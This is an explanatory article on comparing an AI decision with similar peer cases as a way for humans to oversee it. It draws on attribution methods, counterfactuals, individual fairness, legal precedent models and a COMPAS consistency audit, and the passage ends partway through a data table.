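# Comparing AI decisions with peer cases as a method of human oversight

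## Explaining a decision by comparing it with other decisions

Peer comparison is a way for people to oversee an AI system by comparing one of its decisions with others. The overseer is the person who must accept, correct, contest or investigate a decision. They start with the subject case, the one under review, and look for a peer case, real or constructed, that is similar enough that the two outcomes should be consistent. Feature attribution, the more familiar method, explains the decision through the subject case's own input features, such as income or age, and assigns each a share of the responsibility for the output. Both methods belong to explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of complicated models understandable to people who cannot follow the calculation.

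An attribution can seem reasonable until the decision is compared with another, as an invented loan application shows. A bank's AI refuses a loan to an applicant who earns 40,000 a year and owes 20,000. An attribution identifies the debts as the reason, and the loan officer reviewing the file finds that reasonable. But the officer then learns that the same AI has approved someone who also owes 20,000 and earns only 38,000, so the debts don't explain why the first applicant was refused and the second approved.

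The attribution may still be perfectly accurate. Suppose the AI looks at nothing except income and debts, turns them into a score out of 100, and approves anyone who reaches 50. It might score four applicants like this:

| | Debts 5,000 | Debts 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income 38,000 | 72 | 52 (the approved peer) |
| Income 40,000 | 70 | 45 (the refused applicant) |

In the bottom row, raising debts from 5,000 to 20,000 lowers the score by 25 points and changes the decision from approval to refusal, so the debts did cause the refusal. In the right-hand column, raising income by 2,000 lowers the score by 7 points, which no banker would defend. An explanation that compares only the cases in the bottom row misses this oddity.

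The officer now has two decisions that seem to conflict, but can't yet tell whether either is wrong. Perhaps the AI should have refused both applicants. A real file would also include other details, such as a missed payment or a short employment history, and one of those might justify the difference.

### How feature attribution works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one widely used method, LIME. It makes many altered copies of the subject case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a much simpler model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

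$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the case $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues aim for faithfulness, meaning a close match with what the model actually does, only in the neighbourhood of the case. A feature that matters there may matter little elsewhere.

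Shapley values, the other common basis for attribution, come from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain them through a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up to work. An employee's fair share is the profit they add, averaged over all the groups of colleagues they might join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

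$D$ is the full set of employees, and $v(S)$ is the profit when only the group $S$ works. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built the popular SHAP method on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), with features in place of employees and the model's output in place of profit.

A feature cannot simply be removed from a case, so another value has to replace it. One option is to take the replacement values from a baseline case. In the loan example, the baseline could be an applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 5,000, who scores 70. The refused applicant has the same income, so income would receive a share of 0 and debts would receive the whole 25-point loss. This arithmetic is correct, but it does not use the approved peer at all. If the approved peer were the baseline instead, income would receive the whole of a 7-point loss.

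Chen and colleagues show how much this choice can change an attribution. In one example, a simple model uses height, weight and gender, and the baseline sets every feature to zero. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1, even though the man and the model's predictions are the same in both versions. So attribution already compares the subject with another case, often one that no one chose for its similarity to the subject. Some attribution methods would do better on the loan. A method that sampled incomes close to 40,000 might give income a small negative weight, which an alert officer might question.

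### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual is a hypothetical version of a case with some features changed, which an overseer uses to see whether the decision changes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactuals to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, an applicant was refused a loan because of an income of £30,000 and would have received it with an income of £45,000. They define the ideal counterfactual as the one that alters the case as little as possible while still changing the outcome. Producing it does not require examining the model's internal workings.

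"As little as possible" needs a measure of distance, and in the loan example the choice of measure affects whether the overseer sees the fault. A program that counts 2,000 of income as a tiny change would recommend that the refused applicant earn less, which is useless advice but would alert the overseer to the fault. A program that considers only changes a customer might want to make would recommend paying off debt, and the fault would stay hidden. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest one, which would make it more likely that both recommendations would appear.

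A case-based explanation shows one or more similar cases with their outcomes. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys methods that draw on real training data. The basic technique, nearest-neighbour search, computes the distance from the case being explained to every stored case and shows the closest few. A variant finds the closest case that the model decided differently, which gives a counterfactual from a real record. Another finds the most distant case that the model decided the same way, to show how much the case could change without altering the result.

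Researchers agree less about what the closest cases are for than about how to find them. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, defines a similar example by its features alone, so its outcome may differ from that of the case being explained. Poché and colleagues consider such a mismatch a problem because they think a similar example should reassure the user about the decision, and a different outcome is confusing. But the mismatched example is the valuable one for an overseer, because a system that left out the approved peer to avoid confusion would remove the only evidence of a problem.

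### Why this rather than that?

Philosophical work on explanation gives a reason to expect comparisons to help. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His first finding was that people ask why P happened instead of Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. P is called the fact, Q the foil, and the answer a contrastive explanation. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller wrote with colleagues, cites the psychologist Denis Hilton among those who hold that all why-questions have this form.

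The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that a good answer to the question "Why this rather than that?" cites a cause of the fact (what happened) that has no counterpart in the history of the foil (what did not happen). For example, he asks why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late consequence of syphilis. Smith's untreated syphilis is a cause of his paresis, but it explains the contrast only if Jones did not also have syphilis. Lipton adopts this account partly because a simpler one fails. On the simpler account, we explain why Smith fell ill and then show that his illness ruled out the foil, but Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from falling ill too.

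The two loan decisions have the same structure, since the bank could have approved both. The debts were a cause of the refusal, but both applicants had them, so they cannot explain why one was refused and the other approved. Syphilis would likewise fail to explain the difference between the two men if both had it. The only difference left to cite is the refused applicant's higher income, which accurately describes how the model decided but is an absurd reason to refuse someone a loan.

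Lipton also shows that a different foil can require a different explanation. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had one when an equally dry country did not. A lack of food reserves may explain that. Similarly, if the officer compares the refused applicant with an approved one who owes 5,000 and earns the same, the debts become a good explanation again. Whoever selects the peer therefore has considerable power over what the comparison shows. Real pairs also seldom differ in only one respect, a difficulty that Lipton raises but does not resolve.

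### Where the comparison comes from

An overseer can draw on past decisions about real cases, which show what the system did to actual people and can support a concrete grievance. But real cases can be hard to compare because two applicants usually differ in many ways at once. Poché and colleagues also point out that where data are sparse, even the nearest case may be too different to be relevant.

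Constructing a variant of the subject case avoids the extra differences that come with a real peer case. Lipton observes that we would really like to compare Smith with himself in a world where he did not fall ill, and that Jones is a substitute for that unobservable Smith. With a computer model, the substitute is often unnecessary, because the officer can resubmit the refused application with the income set to 38,000 and everything else unchanged, and see the result. However, changing only one field can produce an applicant who could not exist, and the model's output for such a person may mean little.

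The overseer can instead give the same case to a different model. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), also by Miller, separates questions about a hypothetical alternative from "bi-factual" questions about two things that both happened. Questions about two models' outputs on the same input are bi-factual. If one model approves an applicant and the other refuses, the cause must lie in the models, because the applicant is the same. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

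### Treating like cases alike

A conflict between two outcomes matters only if the cases deserved similar treatment. In computer science the standard statement of that principle comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and goes by the name of individual fairness. For every pair of people $x$ and $y$,

$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y)$$

$M$ is the decision system, which assigns each person a probability for each outcome. $D$ is the distance between the probabilities assigned to two people, and $d$ is the distance between those people for the task at hand. $D$ may not be larger than $d$. This tests consistency, which means that decisions on related cases do not break a stated rule connecting them.

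Suppose the loan scores are probabilities of approval, 45% and 52%, so that $D$ is 0.07. One method for calculating $d$, from *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), divides the gap between two people on a feature by the largest such gap in the data. The debts are equal, so they add nothing. If incomes in the data span 100,000, $d$ is 2,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.02, which is less than $D$, so the two decisions break the rule. If the bank's customers have incomes that span only 20,000, $d$ is 0.1 and the same decisions pass. If the decision is a strict yes or no, $D$ equals 1 whenever the outcomes differ, so nearly any fixed cut-off violates the rule for people just either side of it. Dwork and colleagues use randomised decisions for this reason.

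The formula doesn't cover some things an overseer cares about. A bank that refuses everyone satisfies it completely. It also doesn't depend on which applicant is favored, and would be violated just as much if the richer applicant had won. The a fortiori constraint of legal reasoning does depend on direction, because it requires that a case at least as strong as an approved one also succeed.

The comparison therefore depends on the similarity measure $d$. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions another option, in which a human arbiter helps to judge similarity. Studying the data more closely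 may not be enough to find the right measure because, as *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out, in many realistic settings it will not be a simple function of the features the model receives. For example, two applicants with similar bank records can differ in ways that anyone who met them would consider decisive.

Many explanation methods use the model itself to measure similarity. Poché and colleagues describe techniques that compute distance in a neural network's internal layers, or that weight features by their importance to its predictions. These methods suit someone who wants to know which cases the model treats as similar, but they are dangerous for someone checking whether it treats similar cases consistently. A model that wrongly gives two similar applicants different decisions may also place them far apart internally, and the search will then never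 return the peer that would reveal the error. People can also misread the results. A person shown two red, round objects may think the model matched them by colour when it used shape.

### The overseer's tasks

The loan officer's job contains several tasks, and an explanation can serve one of them and fail at another.

To spot an error, the officer must notice that the output is wrong for this applicant. A plausible attribution can encourage overreliance (following an AI's output when it is wrong), as the debts did here. Attribution helps most when the highlighted feature is an obviously bad reason for the output. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. This flaw is very hard to find in raw predictions but easy to see once an explanation lists the ID as a reason.

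An explanation of a single decision cannot establish unequal treatment, because that requires comparing cases. It might still raise a suspicion, for example by showing that a postcode was weighted heavily. Dwork and colleagues note that their condition, that similar people be treated similarly, can be used to detect unfairness in an existing system, even when the measure of similarity uses data that the system never had.

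Someone contesting a decision needs grounds that someone else will accept. A similar applicant who was approved is strong evidence, but a bank may have good privacy reasons for not showing one customer another's file. A counterfactual avoids that problem. Wachter and colleagues list three purposes for counterfactuals: contesting a decision, understanding it, and learning what to change to get a better one.

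Attribution is most useful for learning what a model generally relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism class. Peer comparison could easily have missed this, because posts with the same header words would have received the same label and the decisions would have looked consistent.

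People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanation suits which task. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, gave each of 698 participants one of six scenarios and asked them to rank six explanations of the AI's decision. Overall, participants preferred a complete list of causes to every kind of comparison. In the loan scenario, they preferred a counterfactual and a contrast with an approved customer, and some wrote that they disliked any comparison with other people. All participants imagined themselves as the person affected by the decision, and none had to identify a wrong decision.

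## Legal precedent as a model for explaining machine decisions

Courts in common-law countries have to follow earlier rulings, a principle called stare decisis. A lawyer who wants a particular outcome looks for a past case that ended that way and argues that the present case is at least as strong. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have written programs that construct such arguments and formally defined when an earlier ruling settles a new case. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, applied this work to machine learning. They treat a model's training examples as decided cases and justify a new output by citing one of them.

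Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* that a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) and reasoning from case law both map sets of features to decisions.

### Arguing from cases: HYPO and CATO

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley described an early program of this kind, HYPO, in 1987. It constructs arguments for both sides of a trade secret dispute, in which the owner of confidential information accuses a defendant of misusing it. Trade secrets are hard to define exactly, so HYPO represents each dispute by features that strengthen or weaken the owner's claim. Researchers call a feature a factor if it is either present or absent, and a dimension if it comes in degrees. A defendant's bribe to the owner's employee is a factor in the owner's favour. Disclosure to outsiders is a dimension, because the owner's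 claim gets weaker as more people learn the secret.

Prakken and Ratsma use a small example with three disputes, which Bench-Capon (2021) named in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*. Every feature in the example is either present or absent.

| Dispute | Factors for the owner | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Deception, security measures | Information available elsewhere, disclosure to outsiders | Owner |
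| NoMeasures | Bribery | Information available elsewhere, disclosure to outsiders | Defendant |
| Bribed | Bribery, security measures | Product can be reverse-engineered, disclosure to outsiders | Not yet decided |

The argument over Bribed has three steps. First, the owner's lawyer cites Deceived, an earlier win that also involved security measures and disclosure. The defendant's lawyer then distinguishes that precedent by pointing to differences that make the new claim weaker. Nobody deceived the owner this time, and a competitor could discover the secret by taking the product apart. The defendant can also cite NoMeasures, in which the owner lost, as a counterexample. Finally, the owner's lawyer replies that bribery is as improper as deception, so the absence of deception hardly matters, and that the owner in NoMeasures had done nothing to protect the secret.

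The rebuttal depends on knowing that bribery and deception are the same sort of wrong. CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley built in the 1990s to teach law students to argue from cases, represents that knowledge in a hierarchy that groups its 26 factors, 13 for each side, under more general concepts. Bribery and deception both belong under improper means. One factor can substitute for another, or cancel it, only if the two share an ancestor, and Bench-Capon adds that a closer ancestor makes the rebuttal more persuasive.

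### When a precedent forces a decision

HYPO can generate arguments for either side, but in some cases precedent determines the outcome. The philosopher John Horty formalised these cases in the result model, which rests on the a fortiori constraint, the rule that a case at least as strong for an outcome as a precedent with that outcome must be decided the same way.

*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, 2025) illustrates the rule with a judge who considers three factors when deciding on bail. Strong ties to the community and a history of appearing for trial count in favour of bail, and a risk of reoffending counts against it. The judge once granted bail to someone who had strong ties and posed no risk of reoffending, but had no history of appearing for trial. A new defendant differs only in having such a history. The judge must grant bail again, because a weaker case has already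 succeeded.

To state this formally, let $X$ be the set of factors in the precedent that favour its outcome, and $Y$ the set of factors in it that count against that outcome. Let $X'$ and $Y'$ be the corresponding sets for the new case. The precedent forces the same outcome in the new case if

$$X \subseteq X' \quad \text{and} \quad Y' \subseteq Y$$

The new case must have every favourable factor that the precedent had, and no unfavourable factor that the precedent lacked. In the bail example, $X$ contains only strong ties, $X'$ contains strong ties and a history of appearing, and both $Y$ and $Y'$ are empty, so both conditions hold.

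Suppose that another defendant has a history of appearing and poses no risk of reoffending, but has no ties to the community. $X'$ no longer contains everything in $X$, so the precedent does not force bail. The judge may decide either way, and the decision will become a precedent. Bribed is also open, since neither earlier dispute settles it. Liu and colleagues give such cases a third value, alongside a win for the plaintiff and a win for the defendant.

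Horty later extended the model to dimensions. For each dimension, someone has to specify which direction favours which outcome. A precedent $G$ with outcome $s$ then forces $s$ in a new case $F$ if

$$G(d) \preceq_s F(d) \quad \text{for every dimension } d$$

where $G(d)$ and $F(d)$ are the two cases' values on $d$, and $\preceq_s$ means that the second value favours $s$ at least as much as the first.

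This rule catches the fault in the loan example. Higher income favours approval and higher debts count against it, so once the peer was approved, anyone who earns at least as much and owes no more must be approved too. The refused applicant earned more and owed the same 20,000, so the refusal broke the rule. The a fortiori constraint needs only an order on each feature, whereas individual fairness needs a measure of distance.

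However, many pairs of cases fall outside the rule. If the approved peer had owed 19,900, the refused applicant would have had a higher income but very slightly more debt. The precedent would then require neither approval nor refusal, although any banker would consider the two applicants practically equal.

### Training examples as precedents

Prakken and Ratsma's method requires the training data, the model's output for the subject case and the direction of each feature. It does not require access to the model's internal workings. It builds an imaginary debate between a proponent of the output and an opponent:

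1. The proponent cites a training example with the same outcome as the output. This should be a best precedent, one whose relevant differences from the subject case are as few as possible. A difference is relevant only if it makes the subject case weaker for that outcome.
2. The opponent attacks by listing the features on which the subject case is worse than the precedent, or by citing a training example with the opposite outcome.
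3. The proponent replies that other features, on which the subject case is better, compensate for the worse ones.
4. To answer a counterexample, the proponent transforms the precedent by giving it the subject case's values on the worse features. If the compensation is accepted, the altered precedent keeps its outcome and forces the same outcome for the subject case.

The explanation consists of replies to everything the opponent could raise. If the precedent has no relevant differences from the subject case, steps 3 and 4 are trivial because there is nothing to compensate for.

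In one example, a classifier predicts that a telecom customer will keep a subscription, and the method cites an earlier customer who stayed. Compared with that precedent, the subject has been a customer for three months less and has spent $21 less in total, and both differences make staying less likely. The subject also pays $7 less per month, pays by automatic bank transfer, shares the subscription with a partner and is a man, all of which make staying more likely. The precedent forces the prediction if the second group of differences compensates for the first. An overseer who thinks it doesn't has a specific ground for challenging the output.

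Prakken and Ratsma deliberately do not specify which features can compensate for which. They allow the compensating set to be empty, so the proponent can assert that the differences do not matter. This lets them prove that the proponent can win the debate for any output, as long as there is a precedent to cite. They admit that the justification is weak when the training data force the opposite outcome, but think it is still useful for the user to learn that accepting the output would contradict the precedents.

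Bench-Capon objects that these debates leave too much work to the user. In the debate over Bribed, the proponent has two answers to the point that nobody deceived the owner. The first is that bribery substitutes for deception. The second is that the information was available elsewhere in Deceived but not in Bribed, and that this makes up for the lack of deception. The first answer is sensible and the second mixes up unrelated concerns, but the method presents both as equally good.

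Bench-Capon would organise the explanation by legal issue, as CATO did. The owner could cite a real case, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, on the issue of whether the information was a secret. That case concerned the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade, and Mason won even though the defendants argued that others could easily duplicate it. The dispute involved a breach of confidence and no bribery, but this difference does not matter when the owner cites the case only on secrecy. A peer case can therefore be useful to an overseer even if it resembles the subject case only on the disputed point.

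### What happened on three datasets

Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on 8,124 descriptions of edible or poisonous mushrooms, records of 7,032 telecom customers who had stayed or left, and records of 500 applicants to master's programmes. Each record served once as the subject case, with all the others in its dataset as possible precedents. They then trained classifiers on the customer and applicant data and applied the method to the predictions. They left the mushrooms out of this second test because several classifiers made no mistakes on them.

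| | Mushrooms | Telecom customers | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of best precedents per case | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| Cases in which a precedent forces the true outcome | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Correct predictions that a precedent forces | – | 96.9% | 95.1% |
| Incorrect predictions that a precedent forces | – | 93.5% | 68.8% |

The large number of best precedents makes the choice among them somewhat arbitrary, and an overseer who sees only one may get a different impression from a colleague who sees another. There are so many partly because one precedent beats another only if its differences from the subject case are a subset of the other's. If the subject case is worse than one precedent on income alone, and worse than another on ten features that do not include income, both can count as best. *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues,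 2022) proposed counting the worse features instead and breaking ties by the number of exact matches. This reduced the averages on the same datasets to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6, though the researchers call their definition somewhat ad hoc.

For oversight, the most important comparison is between correct and incorrect predictions. Among the applicants, 31% of the incorrect predictions had no precedent that forced them, against 5% of the correct ones, so a missing precedent was a useful warning of error. Among the telecom customers it was almost useless, because a precedent forced nearly every prediction, right or wrong. Customers with similar profiles often behave differently, and for about half of the customers the data contain a precedent that forces the wrong outcome. When Prakken and Ratsma used a random sample of only 500 customers, the gap was wider, with precedents forcing 76% of correct predictions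 and 59% of incorrect ones. Using more precedents therefore made justifications easier to find but less informative about whether a prediction was correct.

Conflicting precedents can be worth showing. In a public dataset, the method found two for an applicant whom the classifier would admit. One was an admitted applicant who was no better on any feature, and the other was a rejected applicant who was better on six of the seven features and equal on the last. This is the same kind of anomaly as in the loan example. Conflicts are also a sign that a prediction is less reliable. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the best classifier for the telecom data scored 0.89 on customers without conflicts and 0.72 on the rest.

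These experiments involved no users, so they do not show whether the explanations improve users' decisions. The explanations' length may be an obstacle. In the mushroom example, the user would have to read through 21 features to learn that the specimen differs from a poisonous one in four respects, none of which makes it safer.

### The direction of each feature

This approach works only if someone knows which outcome each feature favors. In trade secret law, lawyers can supply that knowledge. Prakken and Ratsma instead inferred it from correlations in the data, so being a man counted as a reason to expect that a telecom customer would stay. If a lender did the same, sex could count as compensating for a low income, because a correlation can reflect past discrimination as easily as a legitimate reason.

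Prakken and Ratsma's model cannot represent features that lack a single direction, such as blood pressure, where both low and high values can point to disease. Features can also affect each other. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024), a journal article that shares its main title with the later thesis, repeats an old example about jogging. Rain and heat are each a reason not to go, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. The result model assumes that features work independently, so it can impose a constraint where there should be none. An overseer would then see two correct decisions as inconsistent.

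Van Woerkom and colleagues also prove that some sets of features will always leave cases undecided, however many precedents there are. Their example is judging a convicted person's risk of reoffending by age and number of previous offences, where youth and more offences both point to a high risk. If a person is older than everyone previously judged high-risk and has more offences than anyone previously judged low-risk, no precedent of either kind applies. Someone has to decide the case on other grounds.

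### The Dutch police's web shop checker

The Dutch police receive thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year, and analysts check suspicious web shops by hand. *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop* (Odekerken and Bex, 2020) describes a system to help them, in which Horty's rule makes the classification itself. The program downloads a shop's pages, extracts features and uses hand-written rules to turn these into factors for or against the shop's honesty. It then compares the shop with earlier cases. If the shop is at least as bad as one judged fraudulent, the advice is "mala fide", and if it is at least as good as one judged honest, the advice is "bona fide". Otherwise the advice is "undecided".

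In their example of the analyst's screen, the advice is that a shop seems to be bona fide. The screen lists two factors in the shop's favour, a Chamber of Commerce number that exists and a valid VAT number, and shows an earlier shop that received comparable advice. It also shows that the advice would change if payments were found to go to a foreign bank account, and that the analyst can check this by making a payment.

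That last item is a counterfactual that gives the overseer something to investigate, whereas Wachter and colleagues wanted their counterfactuals to help the person affected by a decision. Odekerken and Bex included it because they were concerned about overreliance. The analyst can also correct a feature, for instance when the program has wrongly detected a trustmark logo, or add a factor that the program does not account for.

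Many facts about a shop are unknown at first and take time to find out. In *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023) represent each unknown fact by the set of values it could have. If every combination of those values leads to the same result, the case is stable and the analyst can stop investigating. Otherwise, their algorithms identify the facts still worth checking.

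They illustrate this with a small collection of precedents. One is a fraudulent shop with no trustmark, a page of terms and conditions, a fake payment option and two complaints. A new shop has no trustmark and six complaints, and the analyst does not yet know whether it has terms and conditions or whether its payment option is fake. If the option is fake, the precedent forces a verdict of fraud. Whether the shop has terms and conditions makes no difference, because their absence would only make it look worse. If the option is genuine, no precedent decides the case. The analyst should therefore test the payment option and can ignore the terms and conditions. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) extended the approach to precedents that also have unknown facts.

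When the advice is "undecided", the analyst chooses, and the program adds the choice to its collection. The new precedent cannot conflict with the old ones, since none of them applied, and it allows the program to classify more shops in future. However, the rule guarantees consistency with the analysts' decisions, including mistaken ones. If an analyst labels an honest shop as fraudulent, the program will recommend the same label for every shop that looks at least as bad, and shops with that label go offline.

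By 2023 Odekerken and colleagues had implemented a simplified version of the model for this task. The 2020 paper describes the design but does not test whether analysts catch more fraud with it.

### Justifying a decision without showing how the model made it

The web shop checker's explanations are faithful because the program can reach a verdict only by finding a precedent. Prakken and Ratsma's method, by contrast, looks for a precedent after a separate classifier has produced the output. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that its explanations can differ completely from how the classifier works.

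This objection is serious for an overseer who wants to know what a model relies on. Suppose a lender's model refuses people solely because of their postcode. The method could still cite a refused applicant with a slightly higher income and slightly lower debts, which would make the refusal look well founded. If the postcode appeared in the comparison, it would be one feature among many. LIME would be more likely to reveal that the model relied on it.

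Courts expect judges to justify their rulings, but don't ask for a record of their thoughts. Van Woerkom notes that judges use past cases to justify and explain their conclusions. A judge may first reach a conclusion by intuition, but an appeal court will consider whether the law supports the ruling. Similarly, someone contesting a refused loan needs to know whether the bank can defend the refusal in light of other decisions. An accurate account of the model's calculation might not help them much.

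The comparison with judges has weak points. A judge's justification can fail, but the proponent in Prakken and Ratsma's debates can always win by asserting that the differences do not matter. The strength of the justification therefore depends on how much the proponent had to assume. A precedent that forces the outcome is strong support, a list of compensating features is open to dispute, and a bare assertion is hardly any support. The bare assertion was rarely necessary for true outcomes. In 500 records from each of three datasets, Prakken and Ratsma found only one case out of 1,500 in which every best precedent depended on it.

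A judge's ruling also binds later judges, but nothing makes a classifier follow the precedents that the method cites to justify its decisions. Those precedents come from the training data, not from the classifier's own past decisions. A rejected applicant can therefore receive a good justification even though the same classifier approved a weaker applicant last week. *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2026) points out that an archive of earlier classifications can replace the training data. The approved applicant could then appear as a counterexample.

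The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers to avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly, at least when the stakes are high. Prakken and Ratsma report her argument that a separate explanation system must be less accurate than the model it explains, since otherwise it could replace the model, and that it may therefore distract people from correct predictions. They reply that their method makes no predictions of its own and only constructs arguments for the classifier's predictions. This addresses the concern about competing predictions, but the arguments may still misrepresent how the classifier reached its prediction.

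Peters and colleagues tried something closer to Rudin's proposal, using the debates themselves to classify cases. They no longer let the proponent win by bare assertion, so some cases have no justified outcome and others have two. In either situation, the program uses a default, which in their experiments was the more common outcome in the data. They tested this method on four datasets, including one of terrorist incidents, and found that it could match decision trees on some tasks.

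To do this, they had to decide which features can compensate for which, a question Prakken and Ratsma had left open. In the simpler of their two versions, one group of features can outweigh another only if its total importance is more than three times as great. The importance scores are SHAP values from a separate statistical model. The method still decides cases by precedent, but these feature attribution scores determine which arguments about the precedents can succeed.

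## Testing COMPAS risk scores against one another

An overseer can also check whether a model's past decisions contradict one another by using those decisions as the precedents instead of its training data. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending. Van Woerkom's 2025 thesis extends the audit.

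The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. The program uses questionnaire answers and criminal records to calculate the risk that someone will reoffend, reoffend violently or fail to appear in court, and it recommends how closely to supervise them. Its exact formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, obtained through a public records request, and alleged that the program discriminated by race. Van Woerkom and colleagues report a consensus that ProPublica's analysis was flawed, but researchers still use the data. COMPAS also remains of practical interest to jails, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* evaluates it at one in New Mexico.

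### From precedents to a percentage

The a fortiori constraint was originally a rule for decisions with two outcomes. For scores, it becomes a rule about limits: anyone who is at least as risky as another person on every input must receive at least as high a score. As before, someone has to specify the direction of each input. Here youth, more previous offences and being male all point to a higher risk. Van Woerkom and colleagues give this example:

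| | Age | Previous offences | Sex | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant 1 | 30 | 1 | Female | 5 |
| Defendant 2 | 20 | 4 | Male | 8 |
| Defendant 3 | 25 | 2 | Female | ? |

Defendant 3 is younger than Defendant 1 and has more previous offences, so her score must be at least 5. Defendant 2 is riskier than she is on all three inputs, so her score can be at most 8. If COMPAS gave her a 4, her case would be inconsistent, and so would Defendant 1's. The consistency percentage of a collection of cases $C$ is the share of its cases that conflict with no other case:

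$$\text{Cons}(C) = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{number of consistent cases in } C}{\text{number of cases in } C}$$

To compute it, van Woerkom used Z3, a solver that determines whether logical formulas can be true. For a case $X$ and every other case $Y$, the code writes two conditions:

$$\Bigl(\bigwedge_{e} Y(e) \preceq X(e)\Bigr) \rightarrow Y(d) \preceq X(d)$$

$$\Bigl(\bigwedge_{e} X(e) \preceq Y(e)\Bigr) \rightarrow X(d) \preceq Y(d)$$

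Here $e$ runs over the inputs, $d$ is the score, and $\preceq$ means "indicates no more risk than". The top line requires that if $Y$ is no riskier than $X$ on every input, $Y$'s score is no higher than $X$'s. The bottom line requires the same with the cases swapped. The code joins the conditions for every $Y$ into one formula, and $X$ is consistent if the formula is true. All the values are known, so the solver only has to evaluate the formula, but 12,000 cases form about 72 million pairs.

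A single false condition makes the whole formula false, so a case that conflicts with one peer out of 12,000 counts as inconsistent, just like a case that conflicts with thousands. This makes the percentage very sensitive to outliers. The first six rows below come from the journal article by van Woerkom and colleagues, and the last is an invented outlier.

| Age | Previous offences | Judged risk | Consistent without the outlier? | Consistent with the outlier? |
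|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | Low | Yes | Yes |
| 35 | 5 | Low | No | No |
| 45 | 4 | Low | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 2 | High | Yes | No |
| 35 | 7 | High | Yes | No |
| 40 | 3 | High | No | No |
| 20 | 10 | Low | – | No |

Without the outlier, there is one conflict among the six cases. The 35-year-old with five offences is younger and has more offences than the 40-year-old with three, but only the 40-year-old counts as high-risk. The other four cases are consistent, or 67%. The outlier is a 20-year-old with ten offences who was judged low-risk. Everyone judged high-risk is older and has fewer offences, so they all conflict with the outlier, and including it lowers consistency to two cases out of seven, or 29%.

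### Which data suit the test

Before testing the COMPAS scores, van Woerkom and colleagues applied the measure to whether people in the Broward County data reoffended within two years. Only 8.1% of the 5,873 records were consistent. Much of the conflict came from two people: a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who did not reoffend, and a 49-year-old woman with no previous offences who did. Between them, they conflicted with 4,061 records.

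This low figure doesn't indicate a fault, because people don't have to behave as others did. If an older woman with a clean record reoffends, that doesn't mean a young man with a long record will. Judgments about risk are different. The researchers kept only age and previous offences and replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. Consistency rose from 4.2% to 100%.

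The tests also covered two datasets whose outcomes follow known legal rules. One covers Dutch tort law and records whether someone who caused damage must repair it. The other concerns a fictional welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital.

| Data | Cases | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending within two years | 5,873 | 8.1% |
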